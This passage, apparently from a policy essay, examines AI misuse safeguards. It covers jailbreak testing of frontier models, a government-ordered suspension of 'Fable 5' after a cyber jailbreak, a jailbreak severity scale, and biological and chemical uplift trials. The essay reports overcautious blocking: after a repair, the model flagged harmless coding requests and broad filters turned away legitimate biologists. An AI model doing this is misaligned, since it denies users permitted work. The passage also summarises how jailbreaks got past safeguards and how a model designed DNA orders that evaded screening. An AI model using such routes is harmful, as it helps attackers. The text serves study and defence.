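It also shows how much the defence depended on time. If the leak had come in August, site owners would have had no fix to install. Defenders had ten weeks partly because they had a leading hosted model and partly because the secret was kept that long. They had also wasted two years, because a bug that looked harmless in 2024 became dangerous once AI could help exploit it.

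A case from July went worse. WordPress, the website software, published a security fix on July 17. ELLIO's *wp2shell in the Wild* reports that by the next morning attackers had worked out the flaw from the fix and were probing for vulnerable sites, and that mass exploitation was under way within 48 hours. ELLIO's network of decoys recorded more than 11,500 sessions, which were attempts rather than successful attacks on real sites. A published fix shows attackers where to look, so owners who install it a week later may be too late.

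### Slow defences and fast models

The resilience view is most open to challenge in biology. Kapoor and Narayanan think restrictions can delay the spread of a capability by a few months at most, roughly the time by which the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. But the new American screening policy alone takes almost a year to come into effect, and its supporters have set their goals for 2030. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that human and institutional responses may not speed up even if AI progress does. Pilz and colleagues add that some fields, such as biotechnology, may greatly favour attackers, which would make defence difficult even with better models.

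Kapoor and Narayanan can answer that an attacker with a good model still has to get materials, use specialised equipment and master practical skills, and that governments can start guarding those steps now. But they acknowledge that governments haven't done so because resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, all of which the US government is bad at. Restricting a few companies is much easier, since the president can often do it alone. This weakens their case somewhat, because governments may have to rely on those restrictions if they can't organise the better defence in time.

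The Frontier Model Forum supports using both API safeguards and outside defences, and wants layers that fail for different reasons. It expects API safeguards to become obsolete for any given ability once other developers offer it without protection, which makes outside defences critical. Suppose that 50 would-be attackers use hosted models and 50 use open ones. API safeguards that stop 80% of the first group would leave 60 attackers in total, while DNA screening that stops 70% of everyone would leave 30. Using both would leave 18, provided that the people who beat one defence aren't unusually good at beating the other and that those whom the API blocks don't switch to an open model. If all 100 used open models from the start, screening would still stop 70 and the API safeguards would stop none.

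## Whether the safeguards withstand attack, and what happens when they fail

API safeguards that stop 80% of the attackers who use hosted models, as in the example above, are worth far more than safeguards that stop 20%. Nobody can measure this share directly, because people who give up on an attack don't report it. Outside testers measure a related quantity, the time a skilled person needs to get past the safeguards.

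### Expert hours

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, studied more than 30 leading AI systems in its first two years. To test safeguards, its staff pose as attackers and look for a universal jailbreak that reliably gets forbidden answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. The institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

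The effort needed to break the safeguards varied widely. The Institute's staff attacked two models, released six months apart, with requests about biological misuse. For the earlier model, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness. The later model took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. The Institute attributes the difference to extra layers of protection, including better refusal training, classifiers such as Anthropic's, and faster fixes for universal jailbreaks.

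Two models are too few to show a trend, and biology is one of the best-defended areas. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk about the Institute's work, gave figures of five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. The Institute also found that some very recent systems could still be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks, and that models answered some harmful requests without any jailbreak.

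More capable models were not much harder to break. Using results from a public competition, the Institute compared models' scores on a test of difficult science questions with how well they resisted attack. Differences in ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The Institute concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defences, so we can't expect the problem to disappear as models improve.

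The Institute's seven hours is the time a specialist needed to succeed, so it isn't directly comparable to the thousands of hours that people spent on Anthropic's prototype classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. That total combines the time of about 183 people, including many who made no progress. The Institute expects that a novice would take far longer than the specialist. It also warns that its tests measure whether a model complies, not whether the answers are correct or a novice could use them.

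Seven hours is not much of an obstacle for someone who has the skills of the Institute's experts or can hire someone who does. In the invented example based on Clymer and colleagues' safety case, safeguards make attackers spend six days on every useful request. A universal jailbreak is closer to a one-time effort, because the attacker can reuse it until the provider fixes the flaw or closes the account. We therefore can't infer much about risk from the hours in these tests unless we also know how fast the provider reacts.

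Expert hours may also become a less useful measure. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers can automate the search too, they will need computing power and model access more than skill.

### Tests of Fable 5

Anthropic and outside testers attacked the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 before its launch in June 2026. SecurityWeek reported that over 1,000 hours of testing in an external bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that all the testing, including work by the US government, the Institute and private firms, totaled thousands of hours.

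*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the launch documents, gives the results of several other groups:

| Testers | Result |
|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | An answer to a single request about cyberattacks after a few hours, and help with multi-step work after two days |
| Trajectory Labs | Success on individual tasks, but no method that worked generally |
| Gray Swan, private testing | About 2,000 submissions against Fable without a universal jailbreak |
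| 10a Labs and ALICE | No success |

The Institute had completely broken earlier systems within a few hours, so two days is an improvement. Mowshowitz identifies the model the Institute broke as Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5, and concludes that someone with enough skill and motivation can get past the safeguards. Anthropic maintained that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, by which it meant one that unlocks a wide range of cyber abilities. Both statements can be true if the Institute's method worked only for some kinds of cyberattack.

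*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), an independent test published shortly after the launch, used software to make hundreds of thousands of attempts to get the models to answer 7,826 harmful requests. Three other models voted on whether each apparent success was real. Fable and Opus both resisted most attacks. The successful attacks were mainly ones that adapted as they went along, and fixed disguises almost never worked. The requests covered ten categories of harm, many more than Fable's classifiers cover, so the study is probably better evidence about refusal training than about the classifiers.

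Together, these tests suggest that Fable's safeguards would stop most unskilled attackers and delay a skilled team by days. Anthropic warned at launch that some jailbreaks would succeed, and the first one to cause serious trouble came within three days.

### Three days in June

Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, had its researchers test Fable 5 after its June 9 release. They found a way past the model's cyber safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic.

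On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

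Relations between Anthropic and the government were already bad. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that Anthropic had given Mythos to about 50 more organisations than the 111 on a government-approved list. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. According to the *Post*, the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. But a source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release several times and that the government hadn't objected.

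On Friday, June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said that at 1 p.m. Washington time the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a national security threat it didn't explain. Anthropic received the formal order at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

The order was an export control that required government approval before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model, even inside the United States. Because Anthropic couldn't check nationality, it suspended both models for everyone. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, realised the order would have this effect, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told him that this was the goal.

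Anthropic objected publicly that evening. It argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It also said that if the government applied the same standard to every developer, nearly all new releases would stop. It supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic could have avoided the order. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if the company had fixed the problem or paused access when it learned of the problem. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source on the government's side says Anthropic initially refused to do anything, while a source close to the company denies that it refused. All of these sources are anonymous, and each has a reason to blame the other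 side.

### How serious the jailbreak was

Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert who runs Luta Security. She told *The Atlantic* that Anthropic wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, which she wrote for Luta Security, explains that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused to help at first, but the researchers eventually got it to help fix the flaws. They then went through several manual steps to produce scripts that test the repairs. Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work and calls the order "heavy-handed and hasty".

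On June 30, Anthropic reported that Fable had identified several flaws and, in one case, had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Its June 12 statement had mentioned only that Fable identified minor flaws that were already known. But when the company gave the same tasks to other models, it found that Fable had added nothing to what they could do. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 identified the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model.

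Dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that they argued people could reproduce the results with other commercial and open models. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues hadn't read Amazon's report, so their letter is good evidence about what other models can do but weak evidence about what Amazon found.

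One administration official told Axios that other models weren't national security threats, because they were below the level Mythos had set. According to CyberScoop, another researcher's claim to have jailbroken Fable also worried officials, because they reasoned that if people in the United States could get past the safeguards, foreign adversaries could too.

Anthropic's comparison shows that this jailbreak gave users nothing new. It doesn't rule out that someone could extend the method to reach abilities that only Fable had, and the Institute's success after two days makes that worry reasonable. But the government acted within about a day of hearing from Amazon, before the joint review established what the jailbreak could do. Judging by the public evidence, the order was an overreaction to this finding.

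The order may also have been unlawful. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that it was on "very shaky legal ground" because the powers behind it were never meant for AI systems the public uses through an API. Senator Mark Warner, quoted by CyberScoop, asked whether national security or hostility toward Anthropic motivated the decision. These doubts matter for later cases because a government can rely on such orders to stop a dangerous model only if they hold up in court.

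### The repair

Anthropic's technical staff had arrived in Washington by Sunday, June 14. The talks reached an impasse two days later, then resumed. A US official told Axios that Anthropic wanted to show it had already solved the problem, but that the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, judged its changes inadequate. Anthropic then made further changes.

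The resulting classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations on June 26 and lifted the export controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1, 19 days after the shutdown.

Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This is hard to reconcile with the official's account, though CAISI could have thought the safeguards were strong overall and still wanted this one vulnerability fixed. The only sources we have for CAISI's views are Anthropic, which reported the praise, and an unnamed official, who reported the criticism.

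A safeguard that blocks 99% of attempts can also fail against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Anthropic says the few responses the model does give aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. Monitoring should also detect someone who makes 100 attempts. However, the figure covers only the one technique and doesn't show how well the classifier would do against a new one.

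The repair made Fable flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted in June that any fix would make the model less useful for defence, and in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* she argues that this one did. Defenders whose requests the classifier flags get help from Opus 4.8 instead, and most organisations that need the stronger model will never qualify for Mythos. She adds that attackers kept using GPT-5.5 and other models throughout the suspension.

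Neither side quantifies the harm to defenders, but Anthropic's own tests support much of Moussouris's complaint. If weaker models could already do everything in Amazon's report, blocking it on Fable protected hardly anyone, and the additional false positives affected people doing legitimate work. The best defence of the repair is that it might stop people from building on the technique. Moussouris goes further and calls self-limiting models more dangerous than models with no guardrails, but a case where guardrails blocked something harmless doesn't show that.

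### A scale for jailbreaks

Part of the trouble in June was that nobody had an agreed way to distinguish a trivial jailbreak from a dangerous one. In July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores each jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker could do the same with existing tools | The output is as good as an expert's, or greatly speeds up experts, and could do severe harm |
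| Breadth | Works on a single flaw | Works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, and the finder keeps it secret | Already public |

The total determines a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors may raise the result, for example if the flaw will take a long time to fix or the jailbreak is worse when combined with another, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 whatever its other scores would have been.

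The baseline for capability gain rises as other tools improve. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in very widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before anyone else would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would now score zero for capability gain because every scanner detects it.

Amazon's finding would probably have been rated CJS-0 too, because weaker models could match it. Officials should bear in mind that Anthropic drafted the scale during and after a dispute in which it had made this same argument. Still, the principle is sound for deciding whether to take down one model, because removing it does little good if attackers can get the same help elsewhere the same day.

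Comparing models only with one another works less well as a measure of total danger. Suppose five companies' models can all help with the same serious attack, and each has a jailbreak that unlocks this help. Each company can point to the other four and rate the added risk from its own jailbreak at zero, even though attackers now have five ways to get the help. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* described this problem. A better baseline would leave out help that people can get only by jailbreaking another company's model, since that company may fix the flaw at any time.

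The scale also has to lead to action. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity, and it is setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. Its example is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banking systems, and by then much of the harm would be done. Anthropic could also keep this promise without taking the model offline.

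For its next release, Fable 5.1, Anthropic used the scale's terms to report no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. It chose a wider safety margin because the model had stronger cyber abilities, but the improved safeguards still produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch. These results are encouraging, though they don't rule out a high-severity jailbreak.

### The pause of November 2026

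In the autumn, Anthropic delayed some model launches without being ordered to. Amodei disclosed in an essay published on November 30 that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which it had found were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

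The same essay announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. Johnson's article confuses this delay with the release pause and describes the six weeks as a delay of the release. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reports that the six weeks apply to pretraining, which Anthropic moved from November to January. The release pause lasts until Anthropic is satisfied with the classifiers.

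The pause is a significant admission because the company has published more about its classifiers than any other. The designs tested in 2025 and 2026 became much cheaper to run and somewhat more robust, but the models they guard became more capable. A classifier that misses one serious request in a thousand may be good enough for a model that helps an attacker a little, but not for one that can do most of the attacker's work.

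It is also the clearest case so far of a company accepting a commercial loss because its API safeguards weren't ready. In the essay, Amodei writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". The same is true of the risk of misuse, and Anthropic held back voluntarily in November and under a government requirement in June.

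### Whether companies can withdraw a model in time

Stein-Perlman's case for giving API misuse a low priority relies partly on companies withdrawing their models before misuse becomes catastrophic. This works only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to switch off < time the attacker needs

The events of June show that hosted models are easy to switch off. Anthropic removed two models worldwide less than five hours after receiving the order, which no developer of an open-weight model could do. The doubt with hosted models is whether anyone would notice that a shutdown was needed and decide to order it.

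The warning in June came from a business partner whose researchers were looking for flaws, and it reached the government partly because Jassy happened to have a call scheduled. A criminal who found the same jailbreak would have kept quiet, and Anthropic would have had to discover it through its own monitoring. Anthropic has since opened a bounty programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable and promised the government faster reports. The next warning should therefore depend less on luck, but it will still require either that an honest person finds the flaw first or that monitoring picks up an attacker's activity.

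Anthropic didn't think the finding justified withdrawing the models and took them down only under a legal order. It was probably right about the finding. But the first signs of a real disaster could look much the same, with a partial result, incomplete information and a company whose staff honestly believe the problem is minor and have a strong financial reason to believe it. Fable had been public for only three days, so few businesses could have come to depend on it. Withdrawing a model that customers have used for a year would be much harder.

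Acting on every warning isn't possible either. By the end of 2025, the UK Institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, so a rule requiring a model's withdrawal whenever someone found one would have removed all of those systems. If each withdrawal lasted as long as the one in June, 20 reports a year would keep a model offline permanently. Companies and governments therefore need a way to rank warnings quickly. That is the main reason to want something like the severity scale, even if this draft has faults.

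The pause in November is better evidence for Stein-Perlman's view. Anthropic acted before the models were on general release, when no customer had to give anything up and no attacker had access through the public API. Holding a model back lets a company fix a weakness before attackers can exploit it. But the company must recognise the weakness from its own tests, and Anthropic both set the standard and judged whether it had met that standard. We also can't infer from one company's decision what others would do, especially a company with weaker finances or a rival about to launch.

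The evidence supports a limited version of the claim. A provider can withdraw a hosted model within hours, and at least one provider will delay a release if it finds its safeguards inadequate. But if the danger becomes apparent only after release, the argument depends on a voluntary recall, and we haven't yet seen a leading company voluntarily withdraw a popular model from the public because of misuse.

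### What withdrawal can't undo

Fable 5 was available for about three and a half days before the shutdown. If the UK Institute's times apply to the public version, an equally skilled attacker who started at launch could have got an answer to a single request on the first day and help with multi-step work by the third. The attacker would then have had more than a day to use that help, so even a fast withdrawal would have done little to stop them. Anthropic knew of no harmful result from a jailbreak when it suspended the model.

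An attacker who loses access keeps whatever the model has already provided. Working attack code stays useful until the owners of the target software fix the flaw, and a written plan can stay useful for years. Like monitoring, withdrawing access is therefore most effective against projects that need months of advice.

After the API closes, other developers also keep the answers they have collected for training, and anyone who has stolen the weights keeps their copy. Moussouris writes that Chinese models have advanced partly by distilling American ones, and that the loss of Fable and Mythos inconvenienced Chinese developers without slowing them down.

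With 30 days of stored prompts and outputs, the provider can search for other people who used a newly discovered jailbreak, see what they obtained, and warn the owners of software they were targeting. This can prevent some of the harm that withdrawal alone can't, if someone finds the jailbreak before the records expire.

Withdrawing a model can also do harm. The organisations that lost Mythos 5 in June were using it to find and repair flaws in important software, and some of those flaws may have stayed open longer as a result. Even the US organisations that regained access first, after the government's approval on June 26, went two weeks without it.

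## Biological and chemical misuse: the danger and the coverage

AI companies designed their biological safeguards mainly for attacks that need months of advice. The attackers they had in mind resemble the team in Greenblatt's proposal, a small group that relies on a model for long-term help and whose members may have science degrees but are not top experts.

Anthropic's CB-1 threshold applies to any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a known chemical or biological weapon and use it to catastrophic effect. A model reaches CB-2, a higher threshold for new weapons, if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

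### Amateurs and professionals

A government weapons programme already has laboratories and trained staff who can tell good ideas from bad ones. A few strong ideas may help it more than hundreds of hours of tutoring, because its staff can discard the wrong suggestions and test the promising ones. Such a team is also harder for an API provider's monitors to catch, because it needs fewer answers.

The same help may also add more danger when professionals use it than when amateurs do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 amateur groups each have a 0.1% chance of success, that two state-backed teams each have a 20% chance, and that a model multiplies everyone's chances by 1.4. The expected number of successes rises from 0.1 to 0.14 for the amateurs and from 0.4 to 0.56 for the professionals, so the model adds four times as much danger through the two teams as through the hundred groups. But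 governments have more to lose than terrorists do. The threat of retaliation may deter them, and a pathogen that spreads would endanger their own people.

Anthropic cites a 2026 assessment by the US intelligence agencies that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Some of the researchers whose accounts Anthropic closed in 2026 may belong to such programmes. *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* (Tom's Guide) reports that they concealed their locations and the purpose of their work. Some requests came through a platform that served many life scientists, including virologists with ties to civilian and military institutions.

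### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial run in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had very little laboratory experience and were recruited for 39 four-hour sessions. One group could use the internet but no language models. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety classifiers turned off.

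Participants received safety training and a four-hour course on using language models, but no biology instruction. They were given a goal for each task and had to work out the method themselves, choosing materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The three core tasks were to keep human cells growing, to assemble pieces of DNA, and to produce a harmless virus of a kind used in gene therapy. Together these resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff judging the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

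| Outcome | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, among people who attended nearly all sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The models made no detectable difference to the main outcome, but only nine people achieved it. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

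Model users did better on the cell-growing task. Among people who attended nearly all sessions, the difference was statistically significant (P = 0.025). But the researchers tested four tasks separately, and if the models had no effect, at least one of four independent tests would reach that level about 10% of the time. Model users also succeeded at the cell-growing task about six days earlier.

Hong and colleagues then combined the evidence from all five tasks in the trial, in an analysis they hadn't planned. They estimate that the models multiply a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Model users were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, and a very large one is unlikely.

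The specialists in the forecasting survey described earlier expected much more, a fivefold rise in the yearly risk of a major epidemic. The two figures measure different things, since the yearly risk also depends on how many people try to cause an epidemic, and more people may try if they think a model will help.

The trial was easier than a real weapons project because participants didn't have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one process. It was harder because they had only 156 hours and couldn't study at home, whereas the group in Anthropic's scenario might work for months. Models have also improved a great deal since August 2025. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

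### Written tests and laboratory work

By August 2025, according to AI Lab Watch, leading models outperformed almost all expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, even on questions from the experts' own specialties. Claude Mythos 5 scored 56% on this test in 2026, against an expert average of 22%. So the novices in the trial had help from a generation of models that already beat virologists on written tests. Hong and colleagues had chosen the models for their scores on tests like this one.

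The results probably disagree partly because experts write the test questions in technical language. A novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. In the DNA task, the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. People who used the models ordered materials sooner than the other group, but asked for the right ones about as often.

Laboratory work also involves skills that are hard to put into words, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. People with access to models and people without it both named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Over the weeks, those with access came to think models were less helpful, while those without it grew more convinced that models would have helped.

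Errors also matter more in a long procedure than on an exam. A model that gets 90% of its answers right scores very well on an exam, but a novice who follows it blindly through 20 steps has only a 12% chance of getting correct advice at every step, if the errors are independent. An expert would catch many of the errors and carry on.

The novices may also have used the models badly. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% of them never uploaded an image for the model to examine. Those who used the models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells, which suggests that more use alone would not have helped, though better training in how to use the models might have.

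If these explanations are right, test scores better indicate how much a model can help trained scientists than how much it can help novices. In that case, the trial is fairly reassuring about amateurs using 2025 models but offers little reassurance about professionals.

### Tests with trained scientists

Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5 concern trained people more directly. In one, models had to predict whether altered versions of a virus's outer shell would assemble correctly. The virus is a harmless one that scientists use to deliver gene therapies. The company Dyno Therapeutics supplied 1,000 unpublished sequences, so the models couldn't have learned the answers in training. The score measures how well a model separates working shells from faulty ones:

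score = probability that the model rates a random working shell above a random faulty one

Guessing would score 0.5. Mythos 5 had the highest median score in every version of the test, and with reasoning alone it beat a specialised model trained on protein sequences. Anthropic cited this result as a reason for broader safeguards on its new models, since the ability that helps design gene therapies could also help design dangerous viruses.

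This result is not unique to Mythos 5. Anthropic reports in its system card that every Claude model it tested from Sonnet 4.6 onward beat the specialised model, including Opus 4.8, which answered biology questions in Fable 5's place. Mythos 5 stood out mainly for its judgment, because its performance held steady when the testers supplied training data that could mislead, while the other models did worse. Shell assembly is also the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, and there is no human score for comparison.

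Anthropic's strongest single piece of evidence about CB-2 came from a planning exercise. Six pairs, each made up of a biologist with a PhD and someone skilled at using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant diseases, and the other three were generalists. Two of the three generalist pairs beat all the specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. Expert judges estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

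The sample was tiny, with only six pairs. If the ranking had been random, general pairs would have taken the top two places one time in five. Every pair used the model, so the exercise can't show how the general biologists would have done without it. The time saved is impressive, but the judges estimated it rather than measuring it.

In a third exercise, five teams of three worked on catastrophic biological scenarios. They reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but criticism exposed critical gaps in every plan. Across the exercises, reviewers found the model very good at combining published knowledge but poor at producing new ideas. Its designs tended to be over-complicated, and it sometimes carried out a flawed plan even after identifying the flaws.

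These trials used a much newer model than Hong and colleagues did, but they tested written plans. Anthropic couldn't check whether any of the biological designs would work, so we can't tell from its trials whether the gap between performance on paper and in the laboratory has narrowed.

Mythos 5 also had some success in a test of whether models can design DNA orders that get past suppliers' screening. It produced workable designs for two of ten pathogens against at least one screening method, well below Anthropic's threshold for even low concern. Further progress would make screening a less reliable backup if API safeguards fail, because the same model could then weaken both defences.

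### From narrow to broad blocking

Anthropic was the first of four companies to respond to this danger with new safeguards, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. OpenAI followed in July with ChatGPT Agent, and Google DeepMind in August with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. xAI released Grok 4 in July and announced in August that the model needed safeguards. According to AI Lab Watch's summary, the companies' position is that their models might substantially help extremists, but not states, make biological weapons.

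Anthropic's first classifiers covered a narrow range of misuse. TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* quotes Jared Kaplan of Anthropic as saying that the company was trying to "really narrowly target the most pernicious" misuses rather than block all of them. This suited the threat from amateurs, because someone trying to make a known weapon has to ask about particular things, and experts can list many of them in advance.

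With Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic began sending most biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model. It said it no longer trusted a narrow filter because well-resourced attackers might use its models for highly dangerous research, and because the models had become better at real scientific tasks. Both reasons suggest a threat from professionals. A team developing something new could ask about almost any part of molecular biology, so nobody can write a short list of questions to block.

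Anthropic also wanted to release Fable quickly. It estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people who never ask about biology. When it narrowed the classifier in August 2026, it kept the broad approach for the subjects professionals would most want, such as virology.

### Anthropic's judgments in 2026

Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1, though it finds it hard to be fully confident that any model has. It decided that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". In September, it came to the same conclusions about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty about CB-2. In November, it judged that Mythos 5.2 was also below CB-2. Commenting on that release, Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning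 of a sudden jump in ability.

The definition of CB-2 leaves out part of the danger because it covers only models that can replace a world-leading specialist. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 mostly can't do this but can probably speed up expert teams working on new biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". If a team already has its specialists, the danger comes from speeding up their work, not from replacing them. A model can therefore add a lot of risk while staying below the threshold.

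Anthropic seems to accept this, since it gave Fable 5 broad biology safeguards without waiting for a model to cross the threshold. It rates the catastrophic risk from new weapons as low, but higher than for any of its earlier models. It also thinks a determined and highly capable state could have a significant chance of gaining access to the model without its safeguards, for example by stealing the weights.

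*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees that version 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2, but criticises how Anthropic reached that conclusion. The decision rested mostly on the judgment of possibly fewer than ten experts. Anthropic had also disclosed no independent assessment of the biological and chemical risks, although it let outsiders examine a version of the model for other dangers.

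The reviewers also suspect that one of the automated tests understates the model's ability. In this test, models analyse a set of RNA sequences and design better ones. Mythos 5 had already beaten the 90th percentile of 57 skilled human participants at the prediction half of the task. The reviewers estimate that the people had two to ten times the resources of Mythos 5.1, measured by the cost of their time and its computing. A model with a bigger computing budget might do better still, and an attacker with a government's money could afford that budget.

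### Chemistry

Companies often mention chemical and biological weapons together, but most of the evidence they publish is about biology. OpenAI's 2025 announcements said "biological and chemical", but AI Lab Watch found that elsewhere the company made clear it meant biology. Google DeepMind referred to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a group, and AI Lab Watch suspected that it too mostly meant biology.

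xAI did claim to cover chemistry. It said it had filters against chemical weapons abuse, and that even without them its model answered no harmful requests by default and only 1% under a jailbreak. AI Lab Watch found that the model didn't refuse direct requests about making a well-known nerve agent. It allowed that xAI might have intended this, with safeguards that were narrow but effective. Even so, a filter for chemical weapons that permits such requests needs more explanation than xAI gave.

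Anthropic has classifiers for both biological and chemical misuse, but its system card for Mythos 5 has about one page of results on chemical weapons and around ten on biological ones. All the card's automated weapons tests were biological. The chemical evidence came from expert red teamers and from a trial in which seven chemists used the model and three had only the internet. According to the outside review of Mythos 5.1, only three experts gave feedback on chemical weapons for that model.

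The limited evidence doesn't suggest that models are worse at chemistry than at biology. The expert red teamers rated Mythos 5's help as at or near specialist level, higher than the typical rating in biology. In the trial, chemists with the model reported moderate uplift and did significantly better than those with only the internet, though a comparison with three people is imprecise.

The physical obstacles were harder to overcome. Anthropic's testers thought the plans were plausible on paper, but the plans relied on untested physics, and the model couldn't solve the problems of scaling up production. Carrying out its instructions for larger-scale work would have required trained chemists. It also made arithmetic mistakes that people had to catch.

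A contagious pathogen can multiply and spread after its release, so a small amount could start a pandemic. A chemical agent can't multiply, so the harm it does depends on how much the attackers make and deliver. They have to produce, store and move a lot of dangerous material, and suppliers or police may notice at any of those stages. This is a good reason for companies to put biology first, but it doesn't justify publishing so little about chemistry, since a chemical attack could still kill a great many people.

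In 2025, Sharma and colleagues compared refusal training and classifiers using questions about chemical weapons, so we know more about how well the safeguards work in chemistry than about the danger they address.

### Researchers and vetted access

Broad blocking is a serious loss for legitimate scientists because the blocked abilities are so useful. Anthropic reports that its own protein designers sped up parts of drug design about tenfold with Mythos 5, and that nine of 14 protein targets yielded strong drug candidates. Outside biologists couldn't do this work with Fable 5. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes the awkward launch of a model that Anthropic promoted for drug discovery. AI researchers protested when they learned that the model would pass biology and chemistry questions to an older one. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* called the range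 of blocked biology questions "sometimes comically" broad.

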